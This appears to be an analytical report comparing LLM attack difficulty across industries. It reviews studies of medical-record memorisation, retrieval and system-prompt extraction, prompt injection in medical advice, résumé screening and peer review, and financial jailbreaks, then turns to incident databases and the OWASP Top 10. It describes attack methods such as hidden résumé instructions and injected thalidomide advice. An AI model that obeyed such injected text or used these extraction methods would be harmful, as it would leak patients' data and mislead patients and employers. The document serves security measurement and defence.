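Health providers have a reason to train models on their own notes, which record how doctors treat patients. A 2021 study trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on hospital notes and failed to recover meaningful patient information from it. Newer models can leak much more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical records reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 outputs, in a test where the attacker already had the beginning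 of each patient's note.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what an attacker could learn with less. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family doctors, and left names in the notes. They then prompted the model with various facts about a patient and had another LLM check whether the note it generated disclosed a sensitive diagnosis.

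The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis above one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.62 | 0.67 |
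| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The details in the row above, plus the reason for the visit and the history of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Leakage increases most when the attacker knows the details of an appointment, which a relative might find in a reminder email. With those details alone, 95.9% of the outputs contained text copied from the patient's notes, drawn from 2.81 different notes on average.

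A model might also guess a diagnosis from a patient's age or sex. To control for this, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same attack on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, so most of the attack's success came from memorisation.

The amount of copied text can overstate the harm, because 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms a patient didn't have. But doctors often paste old notes into new ones, which can make private details easier to extract. Among the copied passages that revealed something specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, warns that models memorise rare text especially well, while Hayes and colleagues found that repetition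 makes text easier to extract. Pasting may help to reconcile these seemingly conflicting findings, because a detail can be unique to one patient and still appear many times in their notes.

Ronaghi and colleagues also report that the model's disclosures of HIV based on appointment details were all correct. However, nearly half the patients in that test had HIV, compared with about 1% in the training data. Suppose an attack correctly flags 60% of patients with HIV and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a group where half have HIV, 98% of the flags are correct, but where 1% have it, only 38% are. An attacker trying names from a whole practice would therefore wrongly flag many more patients than the test suggests.

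The study's setup is closer to a worst case than to a typical hospital chatbot. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had not gone through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training might suppress copying from the patient data, or it might make the model more likely to answer questions about patients.

The form of the records may matter too. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on de-identified sequences of medical codes. Given only a patient's demographic details, it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis with enough confidence to count. It did better when given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, but some of its predictions were reasonable medical inferences, such as predicting HIV from an abnormal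 blood count. An attacker would also need part of the record already.

### Documents supplied while the application runs

The clinic's patient-message assistant uses a general-purpose LLM that was not trained on the clinic's records but can search them. To extract records, an attacker has to ask questions that retrieve the right documents and get the model to reveal their contents.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six such attacks on collections that included medical conversations and the Enron emails. They divided the number of different target documents each attack retrieved by the total number of documents it retrieved, including repeats. The best attack scored 60.9%.

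The 60.9% is the share of retrievals that returned a new target document, not the share of the collection that the attacker obtained. If 200 questions each retrieve five documents, 609 of the 1,000 retrievals would be different target documents. That is 61% of a clinic's 1,000 records but only 0.6% of a hospital's 100,000. The score also measures only retrieval, and the model's answer may still not reveal the retrieved documents.

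Search software converts text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The best attack worked well only when the attacker used the same conversion model as the target, which required inside knowledge. Without that knowledge, attacks in ordinary language held up better. One of these, called IKEA, asks innocent-looking questions on many topics and concentrates on the topics that produce useful answers.

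Defences that worked against other attacks did little against IKEA. A separate LLM that screened questions for signs of extraction blocked most attacks, but not IKEA. When Qi and colleagues discarded documents that were only loosely related to the question, the best attack's score fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, while IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. IKEA's score probably rose because the search returned fewer irrelevant documents, not because the attack extracted more. A stricter cut-off stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the search miss many documents that honest users needed.

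The IKEA attack gets the model to paraphrase, so it recovers almost no exact wording. That would make it nearly useless for copying a publisher's novels, but a paraphrased diagnosis harms a patient as much as a quoted one. A comparison between industries should therefore measure recovered wording in industries like publishing and recovered facts in industries like healthcare.

Qi and colleagues didn't test access controls, which are the most direct protection. David C cites a rule that would limit the clinic's assistant to the sender's own record, so even a clever question could not bring up anyone else's. The protection fails if the assistant searches with its own broad permissions and relies on the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see.

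### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put passwords or access codes in the system prompt so the model can use them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well various defences protected three such secrets. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and used the responses to improve its next ten. Both attacker and target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

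A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, plus smaller amounts for the assistant's name and for phrases from the instructions. A score of 0.9 therefore normally meant that the response contained all three secrets. Each test stopped when a response reached that score or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 at most |
| Screening messages with fixed patterns and an LLM | 39 |
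| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Labels marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached; highest score 0.10 |
| Output filter alone | Not reached; no leaks |
| All defences together | Not reached; no leaks |

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks a response if it contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues conclude that only this defence withstood the attacks, but their scoring made a perfect result almost inevitable. The scorer looked for the same kind of exact match as the filter, so a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and counted as no leak, a gap the researchers acknowledge. They also report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. Most of the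 researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

The result without the output filter is more informative. Five defences that had each failed alone were combined, and no secret leaked word for word in 5,000 attacks, though 23 attacks did get small fragments. Deep and colleagues present this as evidence that such defences only limit the damage, but for a business worried about a password, there was no damage as measured by word-for-word leaks.

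After 25 rounds, no defence had leaked all three secrets, and several looked strong. The later failures came suddenly, after long periods in which the attacker had learned almost nothing. The difference between 247 and 277 rounds may be due to chance, because each figure appears to come from a single run.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in one response. But each model was also used to attack itself, so Claude may have been harder to attack or worse at attacking.

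A business can avoid most of this risk by keeping passwords out of the prompt and letting separate software use them. Industry probably matters less here than the developer's habits, though a bank that lists its fraud-detection thresholds in the prompt has more to lose than a shop that lists its returns policy.

### Why extraction and injection need separate scores

A single score for "LLM security" would hide which protections help against which attacks. The table shows the main effect of four common measures.

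| Measure | Memorised training data | Retrieved documents | System-prompt secrets | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on no private data | Removes the private data | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Checking access rights before each search | No effect | Limits the leak to what the user may read | No effect | Little effect |
| Keeping passwords out of the prompt | No effect | No effect | Removes the passwords | Little effect |
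| Human approval of actions | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Stops the action if the reviewer notices |

A law firm that rents a general-purpose model and does no training of its own would score zero for memorisation of its files, but its assistant could still show one client's documents to another if it lacked access checks. Those checks would not protect patients' notes at a hospital that has trained a model on all of them, because the notes have shaped the model that every user queries.

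An attacker can still extract data when access rights are set correctly. For example, they could email a lawyer a hidden instruction that makes the lawyer's AI assistant search the firm's files and send the results out. The access check passes because the lawyer is allowed to read those files. An analyst should record this as one event, with injection as the route and disclosure as the harm.

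## Red-team studies within single industries: does the setting change the difficulty?

To score attack difficulty for hospitals, an analyst can attack hospitals' own assistants or use results from general tests, assuming that attacks work about as well in hospitals as elsewhere. The second option takes much less work, but it is reliable only if the industry makes little difference once the analyst knows the model and how the application uses it. Researchers have attacked LLMs doing work from medicine, finance, hiring and academic publishing. Unlike Zahid and colleagues' ratings for education, these studies measure how often attacks succeed, but each covers a single field.

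### Medicine

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a chatbot recommend a harmful treatment (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, JAMA Network Open, 2025). They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and chose a treatment for the attacker to promote in each. In the third turn of a six-turn conversation, their software added hidden instructions to the patient's message. For the most dangerous treatments, the hidden text cited invented research or guidelines. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment in the fourth turn.

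The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small models, and 102 of the 108 attacks succeeded. Without an injection, the chatbots gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 conversations. By the sixth turn, when the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the bad advice.

All six failures involved one model, Claude 3 Haiku. The three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant patient all failed, but most of the other attacks on it succeeded. The subject of an attack can therefore affect its difficulty, at least for some models. Across all three models, however, success barely varied with the severity of the harm, with 33 successes reported in 36 conversations at the highest level and 42 in 45 at the level below. Lee and colleagues may have swapped these two figures, because their list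 has five scenarios at the highest level and four at the level below.

They then tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using only the thalidomide scenario, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. They assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser could rewrite messages before they reached the model. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the chatbot's answer on the screen without fooling the model. The result is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by sending a hospital a malicious letter.

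Medicine also has input channels that many industries lack. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that, when a model interprets images as well as text, an attacker can hide instructions in an image or its metadata. A filter that checks only the text of a referral would miss them.

### Finance

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. They wrote 989 requests for help with financial fraud, market abuse and similar wrongdoing, and sent them to nine models that anyone can download. Three LLM judges labelled each response a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with some general educational information) or a harmful disclosure. If a model resisted, another LLM used the judges' feedback to rewrite the request, for up to five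 rounds.

The attacks succeeded 53.3% to 91.7% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 80.1% to 99.5% of the time within five rounds. But the system prompt told each model to act as a former rogue trader who explains financial crimes in detail without moral judgement. A bank is unlikely to give its assistant such instructions, so these rates probably overstate how easily a customer could jailbreak a bank's assistant.

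The study is more useful for its attempt to measure severity. With the settings that Dimino and colleagues chose, each response gets a score of

$$r = 0.5\,p_{SA} - 0.5\,p_{HD}\,w\,(1 - 0.2\,d) - 0.1\,H$$

where $p_{SA}$ and $p_{HD}$ are the shares of judges who labelled it a safe alternative and a harmful disclosure, *w* is severity (1/3, 2/3 or 1, averaged over the judges who saw harm), *d* is the share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer, and *H* measures disagreement between the judges from 0 to 1. The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score (RAHS) is the average over all requests, and higher is better.

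If the judges agree, a severe disclosure scores −0.5, or −0.4 with a disclaimer, and a mild one scores about −0.17. A plain refusal scores 0 and a safe alternative 0.5. A model that refuses everything therefore gets the same RAHS, 0, as a model that gives severe criminal advice half the time and safe alternatives the other half.

This makes the published scores hard to interpret. After five rounds, attacks had succeeded on 95.9% of requests for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 80.1% for Qwen3-30B, yet the models' scores were nearly equal, at −0.266 and −0.271. Qwen's disclosures may have been more severe, or its responses may have included fewer safe alternatives. An analyst comparing industries would do better to report the success rate and the average severity of successful attacks separately.

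### Hiring

Several research teams have studied CV screening. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, took 150 job-candidate pairs from LinkedIn data and hid four kinds of text in four places in each candidate's profile. Nine models, some of them in two settings, rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if the rating rose.

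The success rate depended on the kind of hidden text and on how much the model reasoned. On GPT-4o Mini, hidden keywords succeeded 6.6% of the time, while hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 21% of the time with extended reasoning.

The success criterion also gives each model a different maximum success rate, because a candidate who already has the top rating can't rise. In a comparison without attacks, a DeepSeek model gave 34.1% of candidates the top rating and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it to 1.3%. Even a perfect attack would therefore succeed for only about 66% of candidates on the DeepSeek model, compared with about 99% on Gemini.

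Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten résumés for an IT support job. One résumé included an added sentence that either praised the applicant or told the model to rank them first, and any rise in rank counted as success. Among equally qualified applicants, success rates ranged from 7.4%, for praise on GPT-4o-mini, to 86.2%, for praise on DeepSeek-V3.2. The advantage shrank as more applicants added the same text, and on DeepSeek it nearly disappeared once about 80% did.

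That effect comes from the activity itself, because applicants compete for a few top places. Two people who attack a clinic's assistant to change different patients' phone numbers don't interfere with each other. Few applicants who attack a résumé screener would face a rival attacker yet. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. At that rate, an attacker in a pool of ten applicants would be the only one about 91% of the time. Over 90% of the real injections contained no explicit instruction, so tests that rely on explicit commands may not represent what employers receive.

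In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) kept the models the same and changed the application around them. In one test, a recruiter without the authority to make exceptions told the screening system to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. The four models followed the instruction 65% of the time when their prompt contained only the hiring rule. Adding rules about who may change what cut that rate to 6%, and also marking the recruiter's text as a user request cut it to about 1%. Most of the models still followed instructions from administrators who had the authority, so the controls did not block everything.

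Roy and colleagues report that similar measures cut compliance with instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. The lower figure can't apply to every model, because they also found that Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying hidden instructions in marked text. They didn't test adaptive attackers, who broke most of the published defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

This experiment included vacancies for legal jobs, but screening lawyers' CVs is a poor substitute for testing legal review. An assistant that reviews contracts reads long documents written by the other side's lawyers. Contracts are full of words like "shall" and "must", which may make it harder for a model or a filter to spot an instruction aimed at the model.

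### Peer review

In June 2025, readers discovered that some academic papers contained hidden text asking LLM reviewers for a favourable review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which researchers submitted papers containing one such text to GPT-4o and repeated the experiment five times. The reviews were positive, but GPT-4o also reviewed the papers positively without the hidden text, and the attack would have looked very successful if the researchers had not checked this. With the hidden text, GPT-4o still included negative points despite the request to leave them out.

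By contrast, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) used real review data and found a high risk that simple injections would manipulate reviews. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since an injection that fails on one model and set of papers may work on others.

Academic conferences can also punish attackers in ways a shop can't. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR classified hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct in 2026. The rule may discourage researchers from trying, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

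### Why the success rates can't be ranked

| Study | Models | Tests | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, medical advice | Three small models | 12 scenarios, three runs each | Unsafe treatment recommended in turn four | 94.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, follow-up | Three larger models | One scenario, five runs each | Thalidomide recommended in pregnancy | 93% |
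| Dimino and colleagues, finance | Nine downloadable models | 989 requests, up to five rounds | Two of three LLM judges see a harmful disclosure | 80.1% to 99.5% |
| Mu and colleagues, hiring | Nine models | 150 job-candidate pairs, 16 versions of the attack | Candidate's rating rises | 6.6% to 99.6% |
| Baxi and colleagues, hiring | Two models | Ten equally qualified applicants, 100 rounds | Any rise in rank | 7.4% to 86.2% |
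| Roy and colleagues, hiring | Four models | 56 résumés, unauthorised request from a recruiter | Model obeys | 65% without controls, about 1% with them |
| *Publish to Perish*, peer review | GPT-4o | Five repetitions | More favourable review than without the hidden text | No effect shown |

The last column is weak evidence that medicine and finance are easier to attack than hiring, because the studies gave attackers different capabilities and defined success differently. Job applicants had one attempt and could change only their own résumés, while the finance attackers had up to five adaptive rounds and the medical attackers could rewrite another person's message. Success ranged from moving an applicant from ninth place to eighth to getting a model to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient.

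Three of the studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which removes one of these differences. Injections succeeded against it in all 36 medical conversations, in 6.6% to 97.5% of Mu and colleagues' tests depending on the kind of text, and in 7.4% or 59.7% of Baxi and colleagues' rounds with equally qualified applicants. Results within hiring vary so much that the medical result could easily reflect a stronger attack rather than an industry that is easier to attack.

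### Evidence that the subject matters little

A fairer comparison would test the same models and attacks on different subjects. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) did this for search systems in which ordinary search software finds documents and an LLM ranks them by relevance. The attacker adds text to a document, either telling the model to choose that document or redefining what counts as relevant.

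Yin and colleagues varied the model, the kind of attack, its position in the document and the ranking method, meaning how the model compared documents. They also compared general web searches with four specialised collections covering biomedical research, debate arguments, fact-checking, and entities such as people and places. They ran 4,096 tests for each combination of model, attack, ranking method and dataset.

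Attack success rates on the general searches closely predicted those on the specialised ones. The general results accounted for about 94% of the variance between models on the specialised collections (r = 0.969, R² = 0.938). Even models of similar size could differ widely. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against Flan-T5-Large, which uses an older two-part architecture, and about 70% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B, on the ranking methods that both could perform.

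The R² of 94% is imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.0003 implies that the correlation was calculated from about seven models, which gives a 95% confidence interval for R² of roughly 64% to 99%.

R² can be high even when success rates differ between settings, because it measures whether the differences between models follow the same pattern. Suppose attacks on four models succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in general searches, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in medical ones. R² is 100%, although every rate is half as high in the medical setting. In the actual study, the success rates were also close, with attacks working slightly better on general searches. These similar rates are stronger evidence against a large effect of subject than R² alone.

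Attacks still worked better on some collections than others, and best on the one with the shortest documents, which averaged about 50 words, perhaps because the injected text made up more of each document. If so, a shop ranking brief product descriptions might be easier to attack than a law firm ranking long judgments, even if both used the same model.

Ranking documents is also a narrow test, because the model has no tools, private data or permission to act, and can do harm only by misranking a document. Even that harm didn't rise with the success rate. Attacks succeeded more often on the entity collection than on general web searches, but they reduced overall ranking quality more on the web searches. To measure that damage, Yin and colleagues added the attack to every irrelevant document among the candidates, which they acknowledge an attacker could rarely do in practice.

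### Evidence that the application matters a lot

The search experiment held fixed most of the differences between hospital and bank deployments, including tools, permissions, input channels and human review. When Roy and colleagues changed only the permission rules and the marking of text, the success rate fell from 65% to about 1%. The kind of task can even change which model is safer, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

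Human review probably works better in some industries than in others. A pharmacist would likely notice a thalidomide prescription for a pregnant patient. A recruiter might not notice that an attack had turned a "no match" into a "potential match", because people disagree about such ratings anyway. When Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to label 61 candidates as a match or not, all three agreed on only 41%.

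The model's explanation may not help the recruiter either. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a screening decision, Roy and colleagues found new problems in the model's justification. In one example, the model recorded unmet requirements as met.

This evidence is compatible with the search results. Attack difficulty may depend little on the subject of a text and heavily on the application's architecture, meaning its tools, permissions, input channels and human checks. Industries would then differ in difficulty mainly because they use different architectures.

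### An experiment to separate the two

To find out whether the setting changes the difficulty, researchers would need to test every model with every attack, in every architecture and every industry. The scenarios should match across industries. For example, an assistant reads a message from an outsider and can change a phone number in a record. The outsider is a hospital patient, a bank customer or an applicant at a recruitment agency, and in each case the attacker wants to change somebody else's number. A program checks whether the number has changed. Researchers test each assistant in three architectures, where it either acts alone, can open only the sender's record, or needs a person's approval.

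The researchers could then fit a model such as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + M + A + D + I + S + \text{interactions}$$

where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, μ is a baseline, and the other terms are the effects of the model (*M*), attack (*A*), architecture (*D*), industry (*I*) and individual scenario (*S*). The left-hand side, the log-odds, keeps predicted success rates between 0 and 100%. Interactions cover effects that depend on a combination, such as a model that resists attacks about drugs but not about payments. The fitted model shows how much of the variation comes from each source.

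Testing four models, three attacks and three architectures in four industries, with ten scenarios per industry, gives 1,440 combinations. At 20 attempts each, the experiment needs 28,800 attempts, far fewer than the 1.8 million in the 2025 agent competition. The small number of scenarios limits the comparison more. If success rates typically vary by 20 percentage points from one scenario to another, two industries with ten unrelated scenarios each could differ by up to about 18 points just because of which scenarios the researchers chose. Adding scenarios or matching them more closely across industries would reduce this error, whereas repeating attempts on the same scenarios would not.

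The attacks also need to be neither too strong nor too weak. If they succeed 94% of the time in medicine, as in Lee and colleagues' study, their success rate can't be much higher in another industry, even if that industry is easier to attack.

The invented results below show why the architecture has to vary separately from the industry.

| | Success rate with human approval | Success rate acting alone | Share of deployments acting alone | Average success rate |
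|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4% | 20% | 80% | 16.8% |
| Banks | 5% | 22% | 10% | 6.7% |

In this hypothetical example, hospitals look much easier to attack on average only because most of their assistants act alone, and assistants that act alone are easier to attack. Within each architecture, banks are slightly easier to attack than hospitals. If real results looked like this, an analyst could measure difficulty once for each architecture and then count how many deployments of each kind an industry has. If hospitals and banks still differed widely within the same architecture, each industry would need its own tests.

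The shares of variance would depend on what the researchers included. Adding one very resistant model would increase the share due to models, and leaving out human approval would probably reduce the share due to architecture. The researchers should therefore publish the success rate for every combination, so analysts can use the rates that match an industry's deployments.

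## Incident records and measurements of live attacks

Incident records could help show how often people attack real deployments and how often a real attack does harm, which red-team tests don't measure. But public databases count different things, and not all of them record the industry.

### Four things a record can count

An attack on the clinic's patient-message assistant could leave a trace at four stages.

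| Stage | Example at the clinic | Who might record it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A patient's message can make the assistant change another patient's telephone number | A security researcher or the supplier |
| Attempt | Somebody sends a message with hidden instructions | The clinic's security software, if it recognises the message |
| Successful attack | The assistant changes the number | The clinic, if anyone checks the log |
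| Harm | The clinic rings the wrong person with test results | The patient, a regulator or a newspaper |

A vulnerability may lead to no attempted attacks or to thousands, and most of those attempts may fail. If hospital software has three known vulnerabilities and banks have logged 500 attempts, those counts don't show which industry suffers more. To compare industries, an analyst should count the same stage in each one, whether that is vulnerabilities, attempts or successful attacks.

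Some incident records describe attacks that used an LLM rather than targeting one, and an analyst should leave these out of the comparison. For example, Claw Times, an AI news site, describes an OWASP round-up of eight incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026. In one, attackers used Claude to automate part of their work against Mexican government agencies. With only eight incidents on the list, including this one would noticeably inflate the figure for government.

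An analyst should also remove failures that involved no attacker. If the clinic's website bot gives the wrong opening hours by mistake, a patient may make a wasted trip, but nobody has attacked the bot. OWASP classifies such errors as *misinformation*, and they have a large effect on its incident data.

### What the databases contain

Vulnerability databases list flaws in software so that users know which versions to replace. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near-harm involving AI. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents. ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies, some of them researchers' demonstrations.

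| Source | What one entry describes | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Advisory Database | A flaw in a software package | None |
| AI Incident Database | An event and the reports about it | Annotators add it for some incidents |
| OECD monitor | An event in the news | Software assigns it |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack or a demonstration | The analyst must infer it from the target |

Databases that record the industry of an incident may define it differently. If a software company supplies a bank's chatbot and an attacker uses the chatbot to steal from a retailer's account, a database could list the incident under technology, finance or retail. For this comparison, the right label is the industry of the organisation that ran the deployment, which is finance in this example.

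One event can also appear in several databases under different names. *genai-incidents*, a community dataset, merges duplicate entries and keeps a history so that old references still lead to the right record. Users can search it by severity, attack vector, year and CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw. Events that nobody noticed are still missing, and databases built from news stories also depend on what journalists find interesting, so a leak from a hospital is more likely to be included than a wrong refund from a shop's AI assistant.

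### Prompt injection in software advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied advisories, which describe a flaw in a software package and list the versions it affects. They searched the GitHub Advisory Database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Some concerned software that had little to do with LLMs, so the researchers reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand and kept the 260 advisories about packages built for LLMs or common in LLM systems.

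Two annotators then read a random sample of 100 advisories and assigned each to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Prompt injection appeared in 18 of the 100 advisories, which implies a share of roughly 12% to 24% among all 260. It came third, behind supply-chain risks from compromised or flawed components (44) and excessive agency (20), which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe.

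In about 13 of the 18 advisories, injection appeared alongside excessive agency or improper output handling, where software uses a model's output without checking it. In one case, an attacker's text could influence the model's input to a tool, and the system passed that input unchecked to a program that executed it.

Security databases normally classify a flaw like this as command injection, a type of weakness much older than LLMs. Shifat and colleagues found no types of coding weakness specific to LLM software. They also found that GitHub's database has no field to show that a model was involved, so an analyst who searches by the standard labels will struggle to find prompt injections.

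The advisories can't be used directly to compare industries either, because a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, could affect both a hospital and a bank. To work out each industry's exposure, an analyst would need to know which packages and versions its deployments use. Installing updates promptly wouldn't remove all of that exposure, because about one in five of the 295 advisories had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

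Many injections would never lead to an advisory. If somebody tricks an assistant that a bank built for itself into revealing an account balance, other organisations have no shared package to update. The figure of 18 in 100 therefore measures how often prompt injection appears among published software flaws, which may be very different from how often it happens.

### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

OWASP used a much larger set of records to help determine its *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August. Earlier editions of this list of major risks relied on practitioners' judgement. For the new one, according to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built software to classify them, and 6,639 had enough detail. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the practitioners'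 vote had 75% of the weight in the ranking and the incident data had 25%.

The table gives the full list. The "Role" column shows where OWASP places each risk in the course of an attack, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a Swiss cybersecurity site. The last column gives the number of advisories for each risk in Shifat and colleagues' sample of 100, which they labelled using the 2025 definitions.

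| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Role | Advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry point | 18 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact | 17 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier | 20 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point | 44 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry point | 7 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting resources) | 10 | Impact | 17 |
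| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact | 0 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Amplifier | 0 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | 8 | Amplifier | 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier | 12 |

OWASP calls all its records "incidents", but those from vulnerability databases presumably include flaws that no criminal ever exploited, so its data mix the first stage of an attack with the last.

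The rankings from the vote and the incident data differed most for prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti.

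The vote's 75% weight may not be enough to explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, and prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the data, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If that risk came second in both, its average would be 2.0, which would put it ahead of prompt injection.

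Averaging scores instead of ranks could produce the published order if voters rated prompt injection far above everything else. If injection scored 10 in the vote and 0 on incidents, and disclosure scored 7 on both, their weighted totals would be 7.5 and 7.0. OWASP's choice between ranks and scores can therefore matter as much as its choice of weights.

How often a risk appears in the combined records also depends on how many records come from each database. Misinformation appeared in none of the 100 GitHub advisories, probably because a model's wrong answer isn't normally a flaw in a software package. Most of OWASP's misinformation records therefore presumably came from the database of AI harms. Suppose prompt injection appears in 18% of vulnerability records and 1% of harm records. Its share would be 9.5% in an equal mixture of the two but 2.7% if nine in ten records described harms, even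 if the attacks themselves were the same.

The list ranks types of risk rather than industries, so an analyst can't use it to determine an industry's risk. It also covers models only as components of an application. According to Help Net Security, OWASP directs readers to a separate list once a model can call tools and carry memory between sessions. OWASP's round-up mapped its eight incidents to both lists, so adding together the incidents from each list would count some events twice.

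### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach public databases. On this view, the count understates the risk, and practitioners are right to rank prompt injection first.

The rival explanation is that practitioners overrate it. The security company Mend.io comes close to saying so in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, where it argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while the most expensive failures in the incident data had no attacker. But OWASP's ranking used incident counts, so it can't show which failures cost the most. Mend.io sells AI security products, as do some of OWASP's listed sponsors, so neither explanation comes from a disinterested party.

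Defensive effort is probably only part of the explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the incident data. A leak is easier to record, because the victims may notice it and the law often requires organisations to report it. A hospital might report in a breach notice that 2,000 patient records had leaked (the impact, in OWASP's terms) without mentioning the hidden instruction that caused the leak (the entry point).

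Classification can hide injections in the same way. If OWASP's software gave each record a single label and favoured the later steps of an attack, it would label only about five of the 18 injections in Shifat and colleagues' sample as prompt injection, because the other 13 also involved output handling or excessive agency.

The invented figures below show why the number of records can't settle the argument.

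| | Strong defences | Few attackers | Poor reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attack success rate | 0.01% | 5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share that reach a database | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Records | 10 | 10 | 10 |

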